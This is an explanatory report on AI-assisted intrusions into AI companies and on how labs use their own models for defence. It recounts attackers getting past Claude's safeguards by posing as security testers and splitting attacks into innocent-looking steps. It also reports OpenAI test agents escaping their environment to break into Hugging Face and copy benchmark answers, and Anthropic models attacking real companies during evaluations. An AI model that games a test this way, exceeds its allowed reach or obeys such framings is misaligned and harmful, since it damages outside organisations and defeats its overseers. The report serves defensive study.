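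AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, but real companies' defenders seem to have missed most of what Hacktron did. OpenAI was one target in a wider Hacktron campaign, which the researchers named "HEIF Heist" after the image format. They sent companies thousands of malformed images and crashed the programs that processed them, but Trent reports that, by the researchers' account, only Shopify noticed. OpenAI's response time of 14 hours is good, but it is measured from when the researchers filed their report. A thief would not have reported the attack, so OpenAI might not have responded at all.

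### What it cost

*Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hacktron spent less than $3,000 on tokens. Trent says that this sum covered the whole campaign, including work on Slack, Meta and GitHub Enterprise, so the OpenAI part cost less. *Researchers use AI to find widespread software decoder flaw* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the researchers used OpenAI's models as well as Claude, and that the flaw also exposed Meta's core products before the companies fixed it. As 李 points out, however, most of the public detail and company confirmation concerns OpenAI, so dividing $3,000 by the number of companies on Hacktron's list would not give a reliable price for a break-in.

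An earlier Hacktron project gives a better idea of how much human work such an attack takes in addition to tokens. In April 2026 one of the firm's researchers used an earlier version of Claude Opus to attack the copy of Google's Chrome browser engine built into the chat program Discord. According to VPN Central's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain*, the model used 2.3 billion tokens, costing about $2,283, and the researcher spent about 20 hours guiding it. The finished exploit chain opened the computer's calculator, a traditional and harmless way to prove that an attacker can run any program.

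During those 20 hours, the researcher kept using output from a debugger to correct the model, which got stuck, lost track of what it had been doing and guessed at positions in memory. If a specialist's time is worth $150 an hour, those hours cost $3,000, more than the model did. The target was also much easier than a current browser would have been, because Discord's copy was nine major versions behind Chrome.

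In July, Opus 5 took about three hours to produce its first working exploit. Some of the improvement since April must come from the change of target, because a browser engine and an image decoder pose different problems. Hacktron also has not said how many hours its researchers spent in July. Still, the improvement is consistent with newer models needing less correction. Attackers would benefit less from lower token prices than from needing fewer hours of expert attention per exploit, because experts are scarce.

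The $6,500 reward drew criticism. Trent cites one commentator's guess that a buyer might have paid a thousand times as much for a way into OpenAI's code. Nobody knows the real price, and honest researchers also earn publicity and customers from such finds. OpenAI said that its award recognised the flaw on its own side and "not the actions against Discourse". Perhaps the more serious criticism is that OpenAI's bounty programme didn't cover the forum. Attackers don't respect such boundaries, and the exclusion gave honest testers less reason to look at the entrance that Hacktron used.

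### Hostile use

Real attackers had already been using Claude for some time. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it had detected in September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology firms, banks and government agencies, and a few of the attempts succeeded. Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude* quotes Anthropic as saying it believed this was the "first documented case of a large-scale cyberattack executed without substantial human intervention".

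The attackers built software that split each break-in into small technical jobs, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, checking whether stolen logins worked, moving between machines and copying out data. Claude did the jobs one at a time, while the software kept track of the whole attack and moved it from stage to stage. A request to check a login looks innocent without the rest of the plan. The attackers also told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. As with Hacktron's practice target, the model lacked the one fact that would have made it refuse.

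Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Outside researchers questioned the figure, as Briefly's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* reported. It deserves caution, because the percentage depends on what one counts. If every action counts equally, a model that sends thousands of requests will do nearly all the work, even if people choose the targets and make every important decision. Anthropic itself described Claude as carrying out technical steps on human operators' instructions, inside a system that people had designed. Only Anthropic had the full records, so nobody else could repeat the calculation.

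Claude was also unreliable. Anthropic said that it often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the attackers had to check its results. A count of the model's actions would not include this human work. Made-up results are a bigger problem in espionage than in writing exploits, because a quick test can show that an exploit doesn't work, whereas an operator has to open a stolen document to check whether it is important.

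Even if the true share was well below 80%, the campaign mattered because a limited number of operators could work on many targets. In 2025 Claude mainly did routine jobs quickly and in bulk, whereas in the Hacktron case it supplied a specialist's skill. An attacker with both could try more targets and break into some that used to require an expert.

Some evidence of hostile use now comes from outside the companies that sell the models. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* analyses files from an attacker who had taken over a server and was using it to attack others. The server's owner, a friend of the research group, copied the attacker's working folder before cleaning the machine. The files show that the attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to carry out most of the attacks, and OpenAI's Codex to a lesser extent. The attacker developed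 exploits for flaws that were already public, as Hacktron did, and looked for ways to make money, including stealing Bitcoin wallets. The sample is one attacker, and probably not one of the most skilled, since OALABS could see the files only because the attacker carelessly left them behind.

No hostile AI-assisted break-in at a leading lab is known, but that is only weak evidence that none has happened. Spies who get in have good reason to keep quiet, and most of Hacktron's targets apparently didn't notice an attack that was crashing their software. Labs also don't always disclose the intrusions they notice. When an intruder got into a forum where OpenAI's employees discussed new technology, the company told its staff and board in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, according to Digital Trends. OpenAI's reasons were that the intruder had taken no customer or partner data and, it believed,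 was acting alone.

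## What happened when AI agents attacked Hugging Face?

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, a week before Hacktron turned to OpenAI's forum, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an AI agent system had broken into part of its network. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself, and no person was directing these agents. Hugging Face did not yet know whose they were. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were its own models, which had left their test environment during a test of their hacking skills.

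Leading AI labs could face a similar attack because, like Hugging Face, they run data-processing software, code repositories and large groups of machines in the cloud. Hugging Face is not a leading lab itself, and much of what it stores is public, but it has described the break-in far more fully than most companies would.

### What the agents reached

The agents got in through the data-processing pipeline, the software that opens the datasets people upload. They used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in it, which let them run their own code on one of the company's machines. Like the image flaw in OpenAI's forum, these flaws were in software that has to open files from strangers. The agents then gained wider permissions, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of machines that work together).

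On July 27 Hugging Face published a much fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier quoted its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* covers the rest of the account.

| What the agents might have reached | What Hugging Face found |
|---|---|
| Customers' datasets | The agents read five, all apparently connected with hacking tests |
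| Customer records | They read only technical data about searches |
| An internal database | They read it but changed nothing |
| Credentials | They took several, which the company has cancelled |
| Source code | They could have changed it, but a review found no changes |
| Public models, datasets and apps | No sign of tampering |
| Published software packages | Clean |

The agents sought the five datasets while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in popular software. The test is hard, and the best model in the results Willison quotes, Mythos Preview, solved only 157 of the tasks. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had guessed it might store the solutions, and had broken in to copy them instead of solving the tasks.

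The findings about tampering are stronger than those about what the agents read. A company can check a published package by comparing it with a digital fingerprint of the original, and Hugging Face's packages matched. Reading a file leaves it unchanged, so investigators have to rely on logs. Hugging Face's network logs ruled out bulk copying from the internal database. As noze pointed out, these findings are Hugging Face's own, and no independent forensic team had confirmed them.

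### AI caught the agents, but late

A large network produces far more security warnings than its staff can read, and harmless activity triggers most of them. Hugging Face uses language models to sort its warnings. The company says this system flagged the break-in by connecting several of them.

AI also sped up the investigation. Hugging Face ran its analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials that the intruders had touched and separated real damage from false trails. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. The speed mattered because a stolen credential keeps working until someone cancels it.

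By then, the agents had already obtained what they were looking for. Their first recorded action was early on July 9 and their last was on the afternoon of July 13, after staff had cut their network access. Hugging Face counted 17,613 actions over those four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. The agents spent roughly two and a half of those days inside the company's own systems, according to a passage that skybrian quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

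Much of the delay seems to have come from the company giving its warnings too low a priority. Several of its security tools picked up signs of the agents during the attack. According to noze, the company failed to connect these signs in time. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports instead that the AI system did connect them but did not alert the staff on call. The weekend probably made the delay worse, because about two thirds of the agents' actions fell on the Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

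If Tech Trenches is right, a better model might not have stopped the attack sooner, because the system had already found the problem but nobody on call knew. Companies could let software disconnect a suspicious machine without waiting for a person, but then every false alarm would interrupt the service.

Hugging Face stopped the agents before OpenAI contacted it. OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop its agents. One of its monitoring tools raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In May, OpenAI's agents had also taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to probe the site, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). An independent researcher discovered the probing only in September. Neither OpenAI nor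 the researchers who reviewed the evidence found a link between the probing and the July attack.

AI could not settle every question about the damage. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a review of the incident for security chiefs, wrote in a post for the training organisation SANS that the agents had left behind scraps of test code that looked just like malicious software. Hugging Face therefore rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, Lee wrote, because this was safer than trying to work out which machines the agents had altered.

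### Safeguards locked out the defenders

Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis by sending its logs to leading models over the internet, as any paying customer would. The logs contained many real attack commands and pieces of exploits, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

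The company switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, where no provider could block it. This also kept the logs private, which mattered because they referred to stolen credentials. GLM 5.2 was good enough to analyse the logs, even if better models existed. Reading the log of an attack is probably easier than devising the attack, so investigators may be able to use a model some way behind the best.

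Hugging Face complained that the attacker was "bound by no usage policy" while its own investigators were bound by one. It guessed that the attacker was using either an open-weight model or a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed. In fact, OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the test. A criminal could not get those models, but could get similar freedom by using an open-weight model or by bypassing a hosted model's safeguards, as the hackers did when they told Claude they were testing defences.

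Hugging Face advised other defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". That position is reasonable because the filters that blocked Hugging Face also block people who want help with an attack, although a company in the middle of an incident sees only that they hinder its response. If providers loosened the filters for everyone, attackers would benefit too.

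Providers could instead approve known defenders in advance. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders only after the attack. Lee argues that a process for granting exceptions cannot replace a model that the company has already tested, and he is right if the exception takes days to arrive. Approval might not be enough either, since GPT-5.6 Sol refuses almost all advanced offensive requests even from approved defenders, although asking it to explain a log is milder than asking it to write an exploit.

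Hugging Face works with open-weight models every day and could set one up in-house during an emergency. A hospital or a small software company may lack both the chips and the staff to do this, which may leave it with no usable model if hosted ones refuse to help.

### Three break-ins that nobody noticed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs.

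All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. When the models came across real companies, they mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

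| Model | What it did | When the target began to look real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and took credentials and reached several hundred rows of data | Carried on in all four runs |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company | Stopped |

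The models needed only basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords and using services that did not require a login. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only when it went looking in July. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic told them, and it had not yet managed to reach the third.

The malicious package was on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers download Python software. PyPI's security system automatically removed it after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. One of them belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malicious code. Mythos 5 collected that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

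Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Even at that low rate, a lab that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect some accidents. Anthropic said its normal safeguards, which it had switched off for the tests, would have blocked the attacks. It also noted that only the newest of the three models stopped by itself. This might mean that newer models behave better, but the three models faced different situations, and Anthropic warned against reading much into the comparison.

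### What ordinary defences could have done

Hugging Face and the organisations in Anthropic's review had familiar weaknesses. Stronger passwords and a login on every service would have closed some of the routes Claude used. Hugging Face's flaws took more skill to exploit, but the company judged that a capable human attacker could have found them too, according to Tech Trenches. Some were mistakes in its settings. For example, noze reports that one shared account had administrator rights it should never have had. Security experts on a panel convened by SANS disagreed about how much the incident changes, but concluded that nothing in the attack was new.

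Attackers can now look for such mistakes with less effort. Forlini reports that most of the agents' actions at Hugging Face failed. But an agent can try again within seconds. Suppose each attempt has an independent one in a thousand chance of finding a way in. An attacker would then have about a 10% chance of getting in with 100 attempts, and a more than 99% chance with 5,000. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face making a similar point, that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

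Real attempts are not independent, which helps defenders who fix flaws properly. Once a company removes a flaw, every later attempt to exploit it fails, however many there are. Defences that only make an attack tedious lose much of their value against agents, because agents do not get bored. Companies can no longer put off fixing an obscure mistake on the assumption that nobody will bother to look for it.

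All those failed attempts should also make an attack easier to notice. The security company Sophos found that the same signals reveal human and AI intruders, although the AI ones move faster. But the failures can hide the attempts that work. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that Hugging Face's staff had to connect thousands of faint signals while the agents kept trying new routes.

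Lee suggests planting fake credentials and fake machines around the network. No employee has a reason to use them, so a single use is a strong sign of an intruder. Agents that try everything they find are especially likely to use them. Such decoys would have suited Hugging Face's problem, because its early warnings were each too weak for anyone to act on.

### How a determined attacker would differ

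The damage at Hugging Face was small partly because the agents were only trying to get the answers to a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's reconstruction, told Forlini that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to its cloud services, they used a mode that simulates the result. They were able to change source code but apparently did not. A saboteur with the same access might have tried to plant a flaw in software that thousands of other companies download. The clean results in Hugging Face's review are therefore better evidence of what the agents were trying to do than of how well its defences would have held against sabotage.

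A determined attacker would also try harder to stay hidden. Sophos considers it an open question whether AI can do this well, because there is no public collection of stealth techniques to learn from and training on programming tasks does not reward a model for going unnoticed. The agents at Hugging Face disguised their messages and cleaned up after themselves, but they also took thousands of actions in a few days. A spy could make far fewer attempts over several months, or steal one useful credential and wait. A system that connects warnings over a weekend might miss that.

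In other ways these accidental attackers were stronger than most deliberate ones. OpenAI's models used a great deal of computing power and included a prototype more capable than its released models. Few criminals have anything comparable, and a state would probably have to build or steal it. The attack is a better guide to what such models can do than to what an ordinary criminal could do in July 2026.

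Some criminals already use autonomous agents to target less capable defenders. The security company Sysdig said in July that it had documented an AI agent carrying out a ransomware attack entirely by itself. In such an attack, the attacker locks up a victim's data and demands payment. Fortune (2026) reported that a newer version of the attack looked specifically for trained AI models on company networks, because they are expensive to replace and their owners may not have kept copies.

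## How do AI developers use their own models to defend themselves?

Hugging Face used language models to sort its security warnings and to reconstruct the break-in afterwards. The leading labs use their own models for both tasks, and to check new code and look for weaknesses before an intruder finds them. OpenAI's models carried out the break-in. In *The Defender's Window*, the company's co-founder Greg Brockman admitted that it had underestimated what its models could do in a real attack, and divided its defences into four parts.

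In three of the four parts of OpenAI's defence, models review code before it ships, sort alerts, and search for routes that an attacker could take through the company's systems. The fourth is ordinary security engineering, such as isolating networks and giving each account only the permissions it needs. OpenAI wants a catastrophe to be possible only if several independent controls fail at once, so that one missed flaw does little harm.

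Brockman tried the approach on his personal website, a simple set of fixed pages. He asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to assess the site's security, and in about 15 minutes it listed 13 issues. For example, nothing stopped other people from forging emails from his address, and some of the site's traffic was unencrypted. The model then spent about an hour fixing the issues. It changed settings through his browser, removed an insecure piece of web software, moved the site to another host and began phasing in protection against forged email.

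Brockman thought many of the 13 issues were probably harmless on their own, and he did not report any attempt to break into the site before or after the changes. The example mainly shows how little effort it takes to fix neglected settings with a model. A lab's systems are harder to fix than a website with one owner, because many teams run them and a hasty change can interrupt a service or a training run.

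### Reviewing code before it ships

In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, reports that Claude writes about 80% of the code the company adds to its codebase. Its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. People cannot read all of this code closely, so models also do much of the reviewing.

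Claude first checks the code for security problems while writing it. When someone proposes adding the code to the main codebase, several review agents each check it for a narrow kind of problem, alongside conventional scanning programs. An agent has to write a proof that any problem it reports is real. When the agents find a new kind of bug, Anthropic adds it to Claude's instructions for writing code. Clinton says that separate agents do not share blind spots, and that if an attacker manipulates one, another may catch the mistake. But if the agents all run on Claude, they may overlook the same unusual flaw, especially in code that Claude wrote.

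A person must still approve every change to some codebases. In the others, people check a sample of the automatic approvals, weighted towards riskier code. A new review agent starts on trial, with a person approving its comments, and staff test it by trying to get malicious changes past it. Clinton does not say what proportion of those changes the agents catch.

Clinton reports that the share of proposed changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, which could be due to better reviewers or worse code. A more informative figure is Anthropic's estimate that its automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. However, the review agents can consult records of past incidents, which would make those bugs easier to recognise unless Anthropic withheld the records for the test. Clinton also does not say how many of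 the incidents involved an intruder rather than, say, an outage.

False alarms can cancel out the benefit of automated review. In *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, which describes Google Cloud's internal practice, Betz and Shah (2026) say that under 7% of the findings from naive AI scanning are real flaws. At that rate, engineers would read more than 13 false reports for every true one.

Google built a system called Mantis to find possible flaws in code and filter out the weak findings. It first summarises the code folder by folder, so that agents can see how a large program fits together without reading every file. One agent uses the summaries to pick out risky parts, and others investigate them. Further agents remove duplicates and challenge weak findings. The system tries to exploit each suspected flaw in an isolated environment before it alerts the developers. A separate group of agents writes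 and tests fixes, and a human reviewer sees only those that pass. Google DeepMind has its own agent for finding and patching flaws, called CodeMender. According to The Stack, CodeMender began as an internal project, and Google now offers it to other companies.

Meta uses AI to remove whole classes of flaw instead of finding flaws one at a time. Some operating system functions are easy to misuse, so its engineers wrap them in safer versions (Meta, 2025). Over more than a decade, they built about 15 sets of these replacements for Android phones. According to NorthSec's *Teaching AI to Secure Code*, a summary of a conference talk, Meta missed most of the benefit because moving thousands of pieces of existing code to the replacements by hand was too slow. Meta (2026) says an AI system can now propose, check and submit the changes across millions of lines of code. This work covers mobile apps,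 so it protects Meta's users more than its model weights.

### Sorting alerts

At OpenAI, models review almost all security alerts before a person does, according to Brockman. A model sorting alerts collects the evidence an analyst would want, assesses whether the activity looks harmless, and passes the alerts it cannot explain to an analyst. Much of the useful evidence is outside the logs. Anthropic (2026) describes how its detection team set out to build tools that also draw on chat messages and internal documents. For instance, a login from an unfamiliar country looks less alarming if the employee has told colleagues about a trip. But an intruder who had taken over the employee's account could post the same message, so a model should not treat it as proof.

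Brockman advises other companies to hand this work to a model gradually. The model starts with old alerts that people have already resolved. It can read logs but change nothing, and a person makes every decision. As the company gains confidence in the model, it moves on to live alerts and finally closes a narrow class of false alarms by itself. OpenAI is also connecting its alerts to automatic responses within set limits, while people still make the decisions with the greatest impact. Brockman does not say which decisions those are. Disconnecting one laptop is easy to reverse, but shutting down a large group of machines could set a lab's work back by days.

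Anthropic limits what its agents can do instead of relying on their judgement. When an alert goes off, Claude reads the logs, looks for the cause, drafts a report and sometimes writes a fix. It can read logs, write documents and post in company channels, but it cannot install the fix. That has to pass through a separate system with its own agent and a human reviewer. If Claude followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a log, it might mislead the staff, but it could not change the service.

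Speed is the easiest benefit to measure. TechInformed reported that Google sells an agent that cuts the review of an alert from 30 minutes to 60 seconds. The number of real attacks that a model wrongly dismisses is much harder to measure, because real attacks are rare. Suppose a company receives 10,000 alerts a day and one of them comes from an intruder. A model that dismissed every alert would be right 99.99% of the time but would miss every attack. To learn how often its model misses attacks, the company would have to stage some and count how many the model dismissed. Brockman doesn't give this error rate for OpenAI.

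Better sorting of alerts also cannot help if people then make the wrong decision. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the staff on call let the test continue.

### Searching for attack paths

Hacktron's researchers got from a help forum to OpenAI's private code through a shared login and an employee's coding agent. Developers can use models to look for attack paths like this one before an outsider finds them. Brockman says that OpenAI's models look for vulnerabilities, wrong settings, accounts with too many permissions and places where one system accidentally trusts another.

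OpenAI's models also test what the company calls security invariants, properties it believes always hold. An example might be that no machine that opens files from strangers can reach the model weights. According to OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, models test whether the company's computing jobs and networks are isolated from one another. Google Cloud's agents check running systems against the company's security standards and start a repair when a setting no longer meets them.

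OpenAI searched hundreds of its systems in a sprint that involved more than 250 people. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes the routine that grew out of it:

1. Codex helps to list the company's systems and match them to the code they run.
2. Agents scan the systems and combine what they find with existing reports.
3. Agents try to reproduce each suspected flaw in a temporary copy of the affected service.
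4. Agents work out which team is responsible for the flaw.
5. Codex writes and tests a fix, people review the important changes, and a further check confirms that the fix is running.

The first step matters because a company can't defend a system it has forgotten. OpenAI's bounty programme had left out the forum that Hacktron's researchers used, and a complete inventory should include such places.

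On the first day of the sprint, OpenAI closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues. Agents later filtered the findings, identifying 37% as duplicates and reproducing 19.5% in running software. The remainder were not all false, since some tests could not run properly. After these checks, OpenAI put its false-positive rate at 0.81%. Codex wrote all the fixes, and OpenAI had to withdraw only 0.53% of them. Follow-up checks found that some fixes engineers had accepted were not running on the company's machines.

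These figures are good for a process that handles so many reports, but they do not account for flaws or attack paths that every agent missed. OpenAI also has not published the total number of findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 53 urgent issues were most of them or a small share.

### Investigating incidents

After a suspected break-in, investigators have to work out what the intruder did, in what order and with which credentials. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* suggests giving a model the logs and asking it to rebuild the timeline, point out missing evidence and draft a rule to detect the same behaviour again. People still have to check the evidence and decide what to do. A mistake in the timeline could lead them to leave a stolen credential active.

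Labs can run their own models without the safeguards that blocked Hugging Face's investigators. Brockman advises other companies to get approval for OpenAI's defensive models before they need them. A lab may still need a backup for its own models if an intruder has reached the machines that run them.

Models can also help after a thief has taken source code, by finding the flaws in it before the thief does. Google's security firm Mandiant used AI agents this way while investigating code stolen from corporate repositories, and they found more than 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*. A lab whose own code was stolen could use the same method, but it would not protect any research secrets in the code, which the thief could read.

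### Watching insiders

Anthropic's current protections do not cover threats from employees with access to the systems that handle model weights, but the company plans to use AI to counter them. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on October 19, 2026, Anthropic said it aimed to build central records of all its critical AI development work by January 1, 2027. AI would search these records for outside attacks and for worrying behaviour by insiders, including the company's own models.

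An employee who misuses legitimate access may not set off an alarm, because the company allows each action. A complete record might show a pattern, such as someone reading about the storage system, requesting access for an unrelated project and then moving large files. But a thief could learn a lot about how Anthropic builds its models from these records, so the company would have to guard them closely. A Claude model that checks another Claude model's work may also have the same faults as the model it checks.

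The roadmap's broader "leveling up" goal, due July 1, 2027, consists of many small improvements to protect the weights and the training process. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of an unpublished list. In October it added the physical security of data centres and the security of the underlying computing platform, because it is building more of its own facilities. It had already prioritised this work over its longer-term projects on isolated environments and on verifying that a model's outputs come from the right weights. Much of the list may be conventional engineering, so finishing it would not show how much AI had helped.

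xAI, which makes the Grok models, has published less about this kind of work. The security section of its risk framework lists encrypted weights, access limits based on people's roles and real-time monitoring for unauthorised transfers (xAI (2026) does not mention using Grok for any of them). It may do so without saying so, since companies have reasons to keep their defences private.

### Anthropic's automated red team

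Red-teaming means attacking one's own systems, or paying others to attack them, to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with people who had entered its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for successful attacks. Both tried to get past the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. These classifiers are smaller programs that check what a user asks and what the model answers.

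The comparison used eight questions and three generations of the filters, or 24 pairs. The automated system matched the best human entry in one pair and beat it in the other 23. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks to months. Anthropic judged the system's findings more substantial overall than the bounties' and declared the goal complete ahead of its January 2027 deadline.

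The roadmap does not explain how Anthropic scored the entries, or whether the system could make more attempts than the people. The 24 results also overlap, because each of eight questions appears three times. Still, beating the best human entry in 23 of 24 results is strong performance. Anthropic can now test a new filter in days.

The automated test of Anthropic's misuse filter provides very little evidence about whether an intruder could steal the model's weights. Someone who gets past the filter receives an answer that the model should have refused to give, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Stealing them would require breaking into the company's network, which the test did not attempt. A filter is also much easier to attack automatically than a live network, because the attacking system can send a request, score the answer and try again within seconds. An automated attack on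 a live network could interrupt services, and each failed attempt might alert the staff.

If an automated system can get past the filters faster than skilled people can, a criminal who builds a similar one might do the same. However, the lab can watch for repeated attempts and close the account.

### Activity and effect

Most of what the labs have published describes how much work their models do, and much less of it measures whether that work made attacks harder or less damaging.

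| Published result | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models sort almost all initial alerts | Activity | How many real attacks they dismiss |
| 54% of proposed changes at Anthropic get substantive comments | Activity | How many serious flaws still get through |
| OpenAI closed 53 urgent issues in a day | Activity, with a likely benefit | How many remained |
| OpenAI's false-positive rate is 0.81% | Quality of the reports | What the agents overlooked |
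| Anthropic's reviews would have caught a third of past bugs | Effect, estimated in hindsight | Whether they catch new bugs as well |
| Anthropic's red team won 23 of 24 comparisons | Skill at attacking misuse filters | How secure the network is |

Anthropic also called Claude's reviews of the company's code "extremely effective at securing Anthropic's systems" when it announced a security product. The company has a commercial interest in making that claim, although its staff are well placed to judge.

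Google reports one of the few clear effects of using AI for defence. In 2025 its security staff learned that attackers were about to use a vulnerability, and an AI agent called Big Sleep helped to stop them, according to Google's *A summer of security*. This is better evidence than a count of flaws, because someone was trying to exploit this one, but it is a single case. Google says it measures how much its agents reduce risk, but *How Google Does It* (Chuvakin and Swierad, 2025) names the kinds of measure without giving any values.

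None of these companies has published a measurement of how much an attacker would have to spend to reach its model weights, or how much AI defences raise that cost. To measure this, a lab could put a harmless file where an intruder would expect to find weights, then give an outside team and its AI agents a fixed budget to reach it. The lab would record how far they got, how long they took and when its staff noticed. It could repeat the test with the same attacking model to see whether its defences had improved, and with the newest model to see whether they were keeping up with more capable attackers.

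Publishing full results would help intruders, but a lab could show the full results to trusted evaluators and publish only the trend. Labs already let outsiders attack their products. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, combined ordinary software flaws with a method of hijacking an AI agent, and got past the protections of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in about half of its attempts. CAISI had used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

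## Are flaws being fixed faster than attackers can use them?

Finding a flaw makes a system safer only once the system is running a fix. Labs rely heavily on open-source software, where flaws are being found much faster than they are fixed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's effort to secure important software with Mythos Preview, estimated that by May 22 Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Companies have been quicker to fix their own code. Attackers benefit from the delay only if they find the same flaws, or learn about them from a published fix, before their target installs the fix.

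### Why more searching can help attackers first and defenders later

The offence-defence balance compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to stop them. Scholars of war often write it as a single ratio. If a $3 million army is just enough to beat a $1 million defence, the balance is 3:1. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that using a single ratio assumes the balance stays the same when both sides spend more. In its models of ground invasions and of attacks through undiscovered software flaws, more spending on both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

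They compare this to a state building a wall along its border. A wall along half the border does little because an invader can go round it, so extending it along the whole border doubles the cost but far more than doubles the benefit. France's Maginot Line did not cover the border with Belgium, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) attributes the same pattern in software to two facts. An attacker can use any flaw that the defender hasn't found and fixed, and an unchanging program has a finite number of flaws. When both sides search little, most flaws an attacker finds are still unfixed, but once both search thoroughly, the defender has already fixed nearly every flaw an attacker could find.

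As attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws, the attacker's chance of having a usable one can rise and then fall. Suppose an attacker finds a particular flaw with probability *a*, and the defender has already found and fixed it with probability *d*. If the two searches are independent, the chance that the attacker can use the flaw is *a*(1 − *d*). If *a* and *d* rise together and stay equal, this chance is 9% when both are 10%, peaks at 25% when both are 50%, and falls back to 9% when both are 90%.

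A lab's systems have many flaws, and one may be enough for an intruder. With V independent flaws, the chance that at least one is usable is

risk = 1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^V

Here 1 − a(1 − d) is the chance that a given flaw is not usable, and raising it to the power V gives the chance that none of the V flaws is usable. The table uses 50 flaws, and its numbers are hypothetical.

| Attacker finds each flaw | Defender has fixed each flaw | Chance that at least one is usable |
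|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | about 40% |
| 50% | 90% | about 92% |
| 50% | 98% | about 40% |
| 50% | 99% | about 22% |

If the attacker's chance of finding a flaw rises fivefold, from 10% to 50%, the defender has to cut the share of flaws it misses by the same factor, from 10% to 2%, to keep the risk unchanged. Going from finding 90% of flaws to finding 98% means fixing four out of every five that earlier searches missed, and those are probably the hard ones. In the long run the arithmetic favours the defender, because an attacker who already finds half the flaws can at most double that share, while the defender can keep shrinking the share it misses.

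When there are many flaws, however, the risk doesn't fall much until both sides can find nearly all of them. If there are 50 flaws and each side has the same chance of finding any given one, the risk is about 99% whether that chance is 10% or 90%. It falls to 39% when the chance reaches 99%, and to 5% at 99.9%. A defender could therefore improve greatly for years and still be almost certain to have at least one flaw that an attacker can use.

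One usable flaw is rarely enough to steal a model's weights. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the attacker's advantage of needing only one success, but also the defender's advantage that attackers must get through every defence. Consider a lab where an intruder has to pass three separate barriers, each with its own 50 flaws. If the intruder has a 92% chance of getting through each barrier, the chance of getting through all three is 79%. At 40% per barrier, the overall chance is 6%, and at 22% it is 1%. Extra barriers therefore add little if each one is easy to get through, but a great deal once each is fairly sound. They also have to be separate, unlike OpenAI's help forum and its staff's coding accounts, which shared a login system.

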